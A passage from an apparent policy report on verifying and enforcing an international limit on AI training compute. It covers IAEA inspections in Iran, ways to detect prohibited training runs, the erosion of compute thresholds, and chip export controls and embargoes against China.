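In the deterrence condition, d × a × C > G, an automatic trigger raises a, the chance that the coalition acts. It cannot make states take part, and C, the target's loss, depends on how many do. Suppose the chance of detection (d) is 0.9, the gain from a breach (G) is 4, and the target would lose 10 if every state joined the sanctions. If a trigger makes action certain but the states that ignore it account for 60 percent of the possible damage, C falls to 4. The target then expects to lose only 3.6, so it goes ahead. If every state would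 join but the coalition has only an even chance of acting, the expected loss is 4.5, which is enough to deter the target.

Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, after years under the threat of snapback. By then the United States had already restored its own, much harsher sanctions, so Iran had relatively little more to lose if UN sanctions returned. Iran is therefore a poor test of whether snapback can deter a state that still benefits from a deal.

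### Inspections and war in 2026

The sanctions did not get the inspectors back into the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over in November 2025. On 28 February 2026 the United States attacked Iran, starting a new war in which nuclear facilities came under fire again. In June the two governments signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran still did not admit inspectors to the bombed sites, and by September fighting had broken out again. That month the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan.

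The Arms Control Association reports that the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026 for refusing access. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, nearly fifteen months after its earlier finding, in June 2025. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight members abstained. Iran's ambassador told the Board that the strikes had made it "materially impossible" to give inspectors safe access. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman who argued more broadly that the attacks had caused what the Board called non-compliance.

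The Council discussed Iran on 27 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China could veto new sanctions. The United States bombed Iran without the Council's authorisation, but it also has a veto, so the Council could not have ordered measures against it.

Military force did more physical damage to Iran's nuclear programme than sanctions had. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. But the strikes also gave Iran a reason, or a pretext, to shut out the inspectors who had been monitoring its uranium. The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is a short technical step from weapons grade and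 enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

In November 2026 IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the agency's Board of Governors that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany cited him in saying that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors away from the bombed sites. Iran has not said what happened to its enriched uranium, and the agency cannot say where it is.

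## Detecting a prohibited training run

The same AI chips can train a banned model or answer questions from users of a permitted one, so inspectors enforcing a compute limit could not search for a forbidden material, as the IAEA does. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what other governments might want to check, including the properties of a training run, a developer's safety tests and how much compute the developer had.

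In the deterrence condition, d × a × C > G, verification determines d, the chance of detection. With the earlier figures of a 60 percent chance of action (a), a loss of 10 (C) and a gain of 4 (G), a state would hold back only if it put the chance of detection above 67 percent. Detection must also come before the run ends, because a finished model is a file its owner can copy.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that most of the measures concerned chips already under monitoring. They think finding undeclared chips is the task most likely to fail.

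### How long a run takes

The formula for training compute can be turned round to give the time a run needs:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

An H100 with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that peak, completes about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for a day or one chip running for 79 years. The power figures below assume about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling.

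| H100-equivalents | Power | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

These are breakout times, meaning how long a state needs to finish the forbidden activity once it decides to break the limit. They apply to a state that already has the chips, data and software ready. For comparison, Lytton's commission took about nine months to report on Manchuria.

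Other proposals are looser than the 10^24 FLOP ban that Scher and colleagues want. Koopmanschap and Barten's list includes one ban at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 290 days even on 100,000 H100s.

Both proposals with a 10^27 FLOP ban would also cap how fast any one group of chips can work. The lower cap, 10^19 operations a second, corresponds to about 10,000 H100s at full speed. At 40 percent of that speed, the chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. A speed cap is easier to check than a limit on total compute, because inspectors can count chips without knowing what the chips are calculating.

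Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. That many chips would take five years to reach the ban threshold, but only 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a developer would need approval. The limit therefore supports the ban much better than it supports the approval rule.

Breakout time also determines how closely monitors have to watch a large site. Inspectors who visited a data centre with 10,000 chips on one random day a month would have about a 10 percent chance of arriving during a three-day run, so large sites would need continuous monitoring.

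### Checking chips inside monitored data centres

Inspectors could start by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to show whether any leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that this could begin immediately if the host government allowed it. Rival states have accepted a similar presence before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

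A camera can show that chips are present, but not what they are computing. Compute accounting is one way to find out. The operator registers every job, verifiers test the register's accuracy, and the operator then shows that too little chip time remains for a prohibited run. A site with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days available in a month. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 29,000 chip-days, so verifiers would have to account for more than 90 percent of the site's capacity to rule one out. At a site with 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99 percent.

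Verifiers can test the register by rerunning part of a declared job. They take the code, the data and the model's state at some point in training, repeat a short stretch on other computers and compare the results. They can check a random sample of entries instead of all of them. If 1 percent of the entries were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one false entry about 95 percent of the time. Verifiers would still have to recognise that entry as false, and the operator must not be able to rewrite the register after learning which entries they chose.

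*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres to detect a prohibited training run. The system would mainly use network taps, which copy the data passing between chips. The operator would commit to its records in advance, and verifiers would check a random sample on computers with no outside connection.

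The isolation matters because rerunning a job gives the verifier's computers access to a developer's code and data. Both sides would need a data centre that they trusted not to leak the code or data, which Scher and Thiergart think would be hard to achieve.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that verifiers could reliably tell training from other work by its power consumption if a well-resourced state were trying to mislead them. Verifiers can still use power measurements to help check a site's declared jobs, by comparing the total power the site draws with what those jobs should need.

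The chips could also record their own work. Some already have security features that control which software they load at startup or protect data during processing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as offering the clearest view of what chips do but facing severe security problems. A government would have to trust chips that a rival's company might have designed, and operators might have to replace chips that were not secure enough. An alternative is to put a separate secure processor beside each chip, inside a casing that detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

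A simpler device would limit how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users in text, which takes little data, but could not work efficiently with other groups on a large training run. Inspectors could check the connection without seeing any code, and building the device would require only minor changes to existing technology.

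A developer who rents chips from cloud companies might divide a large job into parts that each fall below the threshold. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect this.

Baker and colleagues recommend several independent layers of verification, so that a violation missed by one might be detected by another. Three would rely on technology: features built into chips, network taps and sensors. The others would rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. If three methods each had a 60 percent chance of detecting a violation, and their failures were unrelated, there would be about a 94 percent chance that at least one would detect it. The benefit would be smaller if the same mistake or deception could defeat all three.

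If monitors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, they can insist that the operator switch the chips off and then check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes the first task solvable even with today's imperfect tools. They are probably right about the engineering, but a shutdown also stops permitted work, and the host government has to allow it. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave these political and commercial obstacles out of their analysis.

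### Following new chips from the factory

Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record each new chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre.

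Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than rely on searching for secret data centres, because chips are made in a few known factories. A data centre may be hard to find, and improved training methods allow several smaller sites to share a training run.

An installed chip could report its location by exchanging messages with servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server, and replies to several servers narrow the area further. Each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key. The method fails if someone can extract the key, so Scher and Thiergart think it would probably need better chip security than exists now.

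Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking chip production is technically sufficient for now, because no state could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips. In the worst case, the parties could halt production at any plant they could not monitor. Because production is so concentrated, an embargo on chips would also be possible. But tracking production does nothing about the millions of chips that companies have already sold.

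### Finding data centres that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Its catalogue of data centres gave the location of about 15 percent of them, or roughly 3 million.

Governments could probably locate many more. Epoch AI worked from public sources, such as building permits, company documents and satellite images, and looked only for large sites. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, although knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal which building it is in. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without identifying an owner, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

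Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Most of these are probably in ordinary commercial use. But if they were as powerful as H100s, 1 percent of them could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in three days.

Large data centres are easy to identify in satellite images because their cooling equipment is distinctive. Joshua Clymer's program for identifying data centres in these images recognised every one in his sample that used more than 10 megawatts, but missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample is small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but smaller data centres look more like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten add that nobody can rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively hides it.

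How much satellites can help enforce a limit on training compute depends heavily on where states set it. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, so a site with only 1,000 would probably escape notice from orbit. Such a site could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month but would need eight years for 10^26. Satellites could therefore help a great deal in enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but much less with a limit of 10^24. The higher limit would also allow models trained with a hundred times as much compute, which would defeat the limit's purpose if such models were already dangerous.

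Electricity records have a similar weakness, because some factories and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night, as data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The estimate is dated and probably missed many sites even then. The IAEA carries out roughly 3,000 verification activities a year across about 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. An agency of similar size could perhaps visit all the large data centres, but not the small ones. The agency would also need utilities to share their records.

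Whistleblowers may report a violation that instruments miss. Suppose 500 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 99 percent, compared with 18 percent if only 20 people know. In practice, employees' decisions are not independent, since the same loyalty or fear may keep all of them silent, but a smaller project still has fewer potential whistleblowers.

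This table summarises how ready the main methods are, based on the judgments of Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a declared site has, and whether they leave | Usable now, with access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Violations at declared or undeclared sites | Usable now, but reliability unknown |
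| Satellite images | The location of large data centres | In use |
| Production tracking | Where new chips go | Feasible if the main suppliers cooperate |
| Limits on data connections | Whether a group of chips could join a large run | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Rerunning declared jobs | Whether a job was what the operator declared | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
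| Network taps and power sensors | Whether the declared jobs account for the site's activity | Needs research and testing |
| Features built into chips | What software a chip ran, and perhaps where it is | Partly available, but not secure enough against states |

Baker and colleagues expect that determined violators could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Verification research is growing but still young. More than 100 researchers and engineers met at *AViD Workshop 2026* in May to discuss the technical foundations of verification. Shih, Song and colleagues also found, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need further research and testing.

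### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Even perfect monitoring of a compute threshold would miss dangerous models if developers learned to train them with less compute than the threshold. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that had needed 8 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, which is twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

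To keep the original level of capability out of reach, states would have to lower the limit to 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP. A site with 1,000 H100s could do that much training in less than four days, and one with 100 could do it in about five weeks. As the limit falls, every site can exceed it sooner, and so can smaller sites, which are the hardest to find. Better chips add to the problem because they let a site do more calculations with the same amount of electricity.

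The compute needed to reach a given level of performance has plausibly halved every year in the recent past. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one publicly available training method and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of them, and tested the models on fairly easy questions. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the gains multiply, the total reduction is a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year.

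Scher and colleagues would slow this erosion by restricting algorithmic research as well as training. Patel and Han's result suggests that the restriction would also have to cover better ways of collecting and filtering data. A restriction on data work would be hard to define, because many organisations improve their data for purposes unrelated to frontier AI.

However, Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the proposed ban threshold. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. Patel and Han's estimate may therefore be too low for frontier models. For the same reason, a technique developed for a run of 10^26 FLOP might help much less with one of 10^24, so the lower threshold might erode more slowly than progress at the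 frontier suggests.

Recent pretraining results from OpenAI indicate that progress has accelerated. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed pretraining loss as a basis for shared safety standards.

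In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same unpublished sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

A company can reduce loss by using more compute, which a threshold would catch, so falling loss does not by itself show that the threshold is eroding. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) attributes the sudden improvement to both research and compute. gw argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity within a few months. On this account, some of the improvement was a one-off, and only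 the part that came from research would weaken a compute limit.

According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity gave more weight to efficiency, saying that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from getting more out of the same compute. Readers cannot tell from the published losses how large that part is without knowing how much compute each model used. But even gw's more cautious explanation includes two years of better methods, so a fixed compute threshold would have become less effective.

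States could set the limit in terms of loss instead. A developer who reached the forbidden loss with less compute would still be in breach, so the amount of compute allowed would fall automatically as methods improved. But verifiers cannot measure loss by counting chips, and would need access to each model. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss also depends on how a developer divides text into pieces and what data it uses, which makes models from different companies hard to compare.

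### Reinforcement learning and inference

A limit on pretraining would miss much of what makes current models capable, even if states could measure pretraining well. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference.

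Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss record in December 2026. In the accompanying article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he supports shared measures for pacing AI development but warns that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica, drawing on Anthropic's comments, adds that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

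A limit on total training compute could include reinforcement learning, but states would have to agree on what to count. Generating one piece of text, called a token, takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) for each of a model's adjustable numbers, or parameters. Learning from a token takes about six. If a model with 100 billion parameters generates 4 trillion tokens of attempted answers and learns from 1 trillion of them, generating takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP and learning takes 6 × 10^23. The total of 1.4 × 10^24 exceeds the proposed ban threshold, but the learning alone does not.

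Generating practice answers and answering customers are both inference, which means running a model without adjusting it. Verifiers therefore have to know how the answers are used afterwards as well as what the chips did. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identifies the choice of which activities to count as a main difficulty in setting standards. Scher and colleagues propose a separate, stricter ban on further training of an existing model, with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP. This ban covers more of the danger, but it is harder to enforce because 100 H100s could do that much training in 29 days.

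Even without further training, a model often solves a problem better when it spends more computation on it during inference. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures sped up around the time developers began using more inference and reinforcement learning. One measure, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, did not show the same acceleration.

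A training limit would not control how people used existing models. A rule about inference would be harder to verify, because inference requires far fewer chips than frontier training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that checks on inference would give high confidence only if monitors covered virtually all the relevant groups of chips. The connection limits that Scher and Thiergart favour would not help, because they are designed to allow inference.

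For these reasons, the forum version of *A System Overview* predicts that checking only a model's total training FLOP, or how a site divides its time between training and inference, will not be enough. Verifiers would also need to know which models the chips were running and for what purpose.

### Auditing all of a company's compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to collect that information from AI companies. They want each company to disclose how it divides its chips between developing more capable AI and other uses, such as serving customers. Their procedure has four steps:

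1. The company logs every job, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. For research it also records the code and data, and for inference it records the model and whether the results feed into training.
2. People and AI systems classify the jobs according to whether they help to make AI more capable. They convert the time on different chips into a common unit and estimate how much capacity stood idle.
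3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of a random sample of projects that it classified as unrelated to capabilities.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

In their invented example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 percent for customers. Governments or the companies could then cap the research share. In a blog post on the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. They do not expect that to be enough, and would use the time to establish a more durable agreement.

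The procedure covers reinforcement learning better than a limit on pretraining would, because the practice answers a model generates count as part of the company's internal inference, and auditors can classify them by purpose. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on AI research would need a similar procedure. Otherwise a company could follow a rule on its monitored chips and ignore it on the rest.

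Dean and Larsen do not consider the basic procedure robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would be under great pressure to misreport. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with additional measures, even under such pressure. This is their estimate for an untested system, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

An error of 6 percent would be tolerable for some rules but too large for others. If the error is 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent, the cap, might be using 21 percent. That would be a serious breach, but the cap would still have forced a large reduction from 64 percent. A ban on individual runs needs much greater accuracy, because 6 percent of the capacity of a company with a million H100s would be enough for 29 runs of 10^24 FLOP in two weeks.

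Auditors also can only examine the compute they know about. Dean and Larsen's proposal is designed for companies, and a government running a secret project could keep its chips out of the accounts. Auditing would strengthen the checks on known chips, but states would still have to track chip production and search for undeclared sites.

### How much uncertainty states would accept

More access would make most of these checks more reliable but would also expose more secrets. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it could accept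 and how much spying it would risk, rather than on a technical calculation.

Daley sees the same conflict in an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs. Detailed records would make cheating harder but could reveal military projects or valuable training methods. Better AI tools for analysing the records would help verifiers both detect violations and infer secrets. A government might respond by restricting access, which would leave its rival less certain and give domestic opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more inspections.

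Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at how 33 arms control treaties handled inspection. States inspected each other in nearly all the bilateral treaties, while about half of the multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors. These institutions also relied much more on cameras, sensors and other remote monitoring. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international agency that would monitor computing continuously and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

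Such an agency would have trouble hiring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The agency would also have to revise its procedures far more often than chemical weapons inspectors do, since AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

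Rival governments might accept some doubt about each other's compliance if each thought the other would gain little from a small violation. They would accept much less if they believed that the first country to build a very advanced system could dominate the rest. Daley notes that a country expecting to win such a race would have little reason to allow monitoring. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many inspections to allow, and the test ban treaty they signed in 1963 did not cover underground tests.

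## Cutting off AI chips as a sanction

If a state broke a limit on training compute, other governments could block sales of AI chips to it. They would be well placed to do so because a few companies control several steps in making the chips. But chips last for years, so a state that already had enough could finish a banned training run long before an embargo did it much harm.

### Choke points in the supply chain

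An embargo planner would look for steps in chipmaking that only one or a few companies can perform. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading AI chips. The other choke points are ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print circuits; TSMC; and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. These suppliers are also the ones that make chip tracking feasible. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, no other company matches TSMC's packaging in scale or in yield (the share of finished chips that work).

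| What the senders withhold | Main companies | Home countries | When the target would feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia and other designers | United States | When the next delivery fails to arrive |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Within months, as orders in production run out |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | When its chipmakers use up their stocks |
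| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Over years, as its factories fall behind |

A ban on finished chips would be enough against a country with no chip industry. China designs and makes its own AI chips, so an embargo on China would also have to cover memory and chipmaking equipment. Of the eight proposed AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three would restrict exports of AI chips, but only two would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

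Oil production was also concentrated in 1935, when the United States produced more than half the world's supply. But the United States was outside the League, and its president had no legal power to stop oil exports. Smaller producers could also sell to Italy. Today the United States designs the AI chips, and the other choke points are in places that rely on it for military support. No outside supplier could replace ASML or TSMC within a few years.

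American law also reaches further than it did in 1935. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls can apply to goods made entirely abroad if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. TSMC depends on American equipment, so the United States can forbid it to ship advanced chips from Taiwan to China. The League had no comparable power over companies in countries that had not joined.

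### American controls since 2022

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes these controls as coordinated with the Netherlands and Japan, but their matching restrictions on equipment did not take effect until the second half of 2023. Chinese chipmakers bought heavily in the meantime, much as Italy had stored oil while the League discussed an embargo.

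In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers and required licences for AI chips across most of the world. American companies and allied governments protested. In May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

The controls allow some licensed chip sales to China, so they are not a full embargo. The Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, January 2026) set new conditions for licensing some of these sales. It limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. Production for China must not take factory capacity away from American customers, and Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

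### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally use chips abroad that it was not allowed to import. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this was because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

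On 16 November 2026, BIS filed a rule that closed much of this gap, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two new licence requirements.

The first requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies count as Chinese, because a company is classed by where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it receives the chips. Data centres that already served them have 90 days to obtain a licence.

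The rule sets its threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. These would take about 38 days to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, but more than ten years for one of 10^26. The rule could therefore obstruct frontier training while allowing a 10^24 FLOP run, which Scher and colleagues would ban.

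The second requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of the five is under an arms embargo, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged them to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies with American headquarters can still receive chips there without a licence if the exporter reports the transaction.

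The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this happen before, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

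President Trump acknowledged tension between the two departments. He suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Trump was leaving for Asia that day and expected to meet Xi Jinping there. Similarly, the United States overlooked Pakistan's nuclear work in the 1980s because it wanted Pakistan's cooperation on something else.

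### The Megaspeed investigation

The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud-computing company. Megaspeed provides Chinese companies with computing power from chips in South-East Asian data centres. American authorities suspect that it also diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China, which would have violated export controls even before the new rule.

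According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring found suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement, published on 17 November 2026, announced no charges against Megaspeed.

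Singapore's government confirmed that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers that were shipped through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that police found too little evidence to conclude that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over these declarations, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role. Singapore is still investigating the company and six other people, and Malaysia is investigating whether anyone re-exported chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

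The public evidence therefore does not show whether Megaspeed diverted chips, or how many. In other cases, the Justice Department has charged seventeen people in six investigations into alleged chip smuggling worth billions of dollars.

Investigators had not publicly resolved the Megaspeed case after two years, even with Nvidia's sales records and help from Singapore. Members of a compute agreement could not wait that long, since a banned training run might take only a month. They would need to know where chips were before anyone suspected a breach.

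### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

The controls have not kept Chinese developers far from the frontier. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 controls. It then made R1 from V3. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, but DeepSeek could keep using the ones it had.

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. The gap may be wider for particular skills. In October, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind on cybersecurity.

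The controls may still have had an effect despite these comparisons, because without them there might have been no gap at all. Chinese developers can also learn from methods published abroad, which lets them stay close with less computing power of their own. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips troubled the company more than a lack of money.

There are clearer signs that China's chip supply is restricted. Epoch AI attributed only about one in eighteen of the world's frontier AI chips to China, though the true share may be higher. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but he also warned that China was catching up quickly. That September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei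 planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026.

Even the lower figure is large compared with what a banned run would need. If each of the 200,000 chips were half as powerful as an H100, together they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. A country with far too few chips to match American companies in serving customers can therefore still have more than enough to break a compute limit.

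The controls have probably reduced how much AI Chinese companies can run more than they have reduced the quality of those companies' best models. This may help a government competing with China, but it would not stop a prohibited training run.

### New chips and installed chips

An embargo stops the supply of new chips, but a data centre can go on using the chips it already has. Oil, by contrast, is used up, and Italy's stocks in early 1936 would have lasted only about three months.

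Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents and expects to add another million every year. The table shows how an embargo would affect it if it made no chips at home, and if it made 300,000 H100-equivalents a year. The figures assume that no chips wear out.

| Time since the embargo began | Chips it would have had | Chips with no domestic production | Chips with domestic production |
|---|---|---|---|
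| 1 month | 1.08 million | 1 million (8% fewer) | 1.03 million (5% fewer) |
| 3 months | 1.25 million | 1 million (20% fewer) | 1.08 million (14% fewer) |
| 1 year | 2 million | 1 million (50% fewer) | 1.3 million (35% fewer) |
| 2 years | 3 million | 1 million (67% fewer) | 1.6 million (47% fewer) |

A million H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days, or one of 10^27 in a month. By the end of that month, the embargo would have left the country with at most 8 percent less computing power than it had expected to have. After two years the shortfall would be very large, but the country would have had its new model for nearly all of that time.

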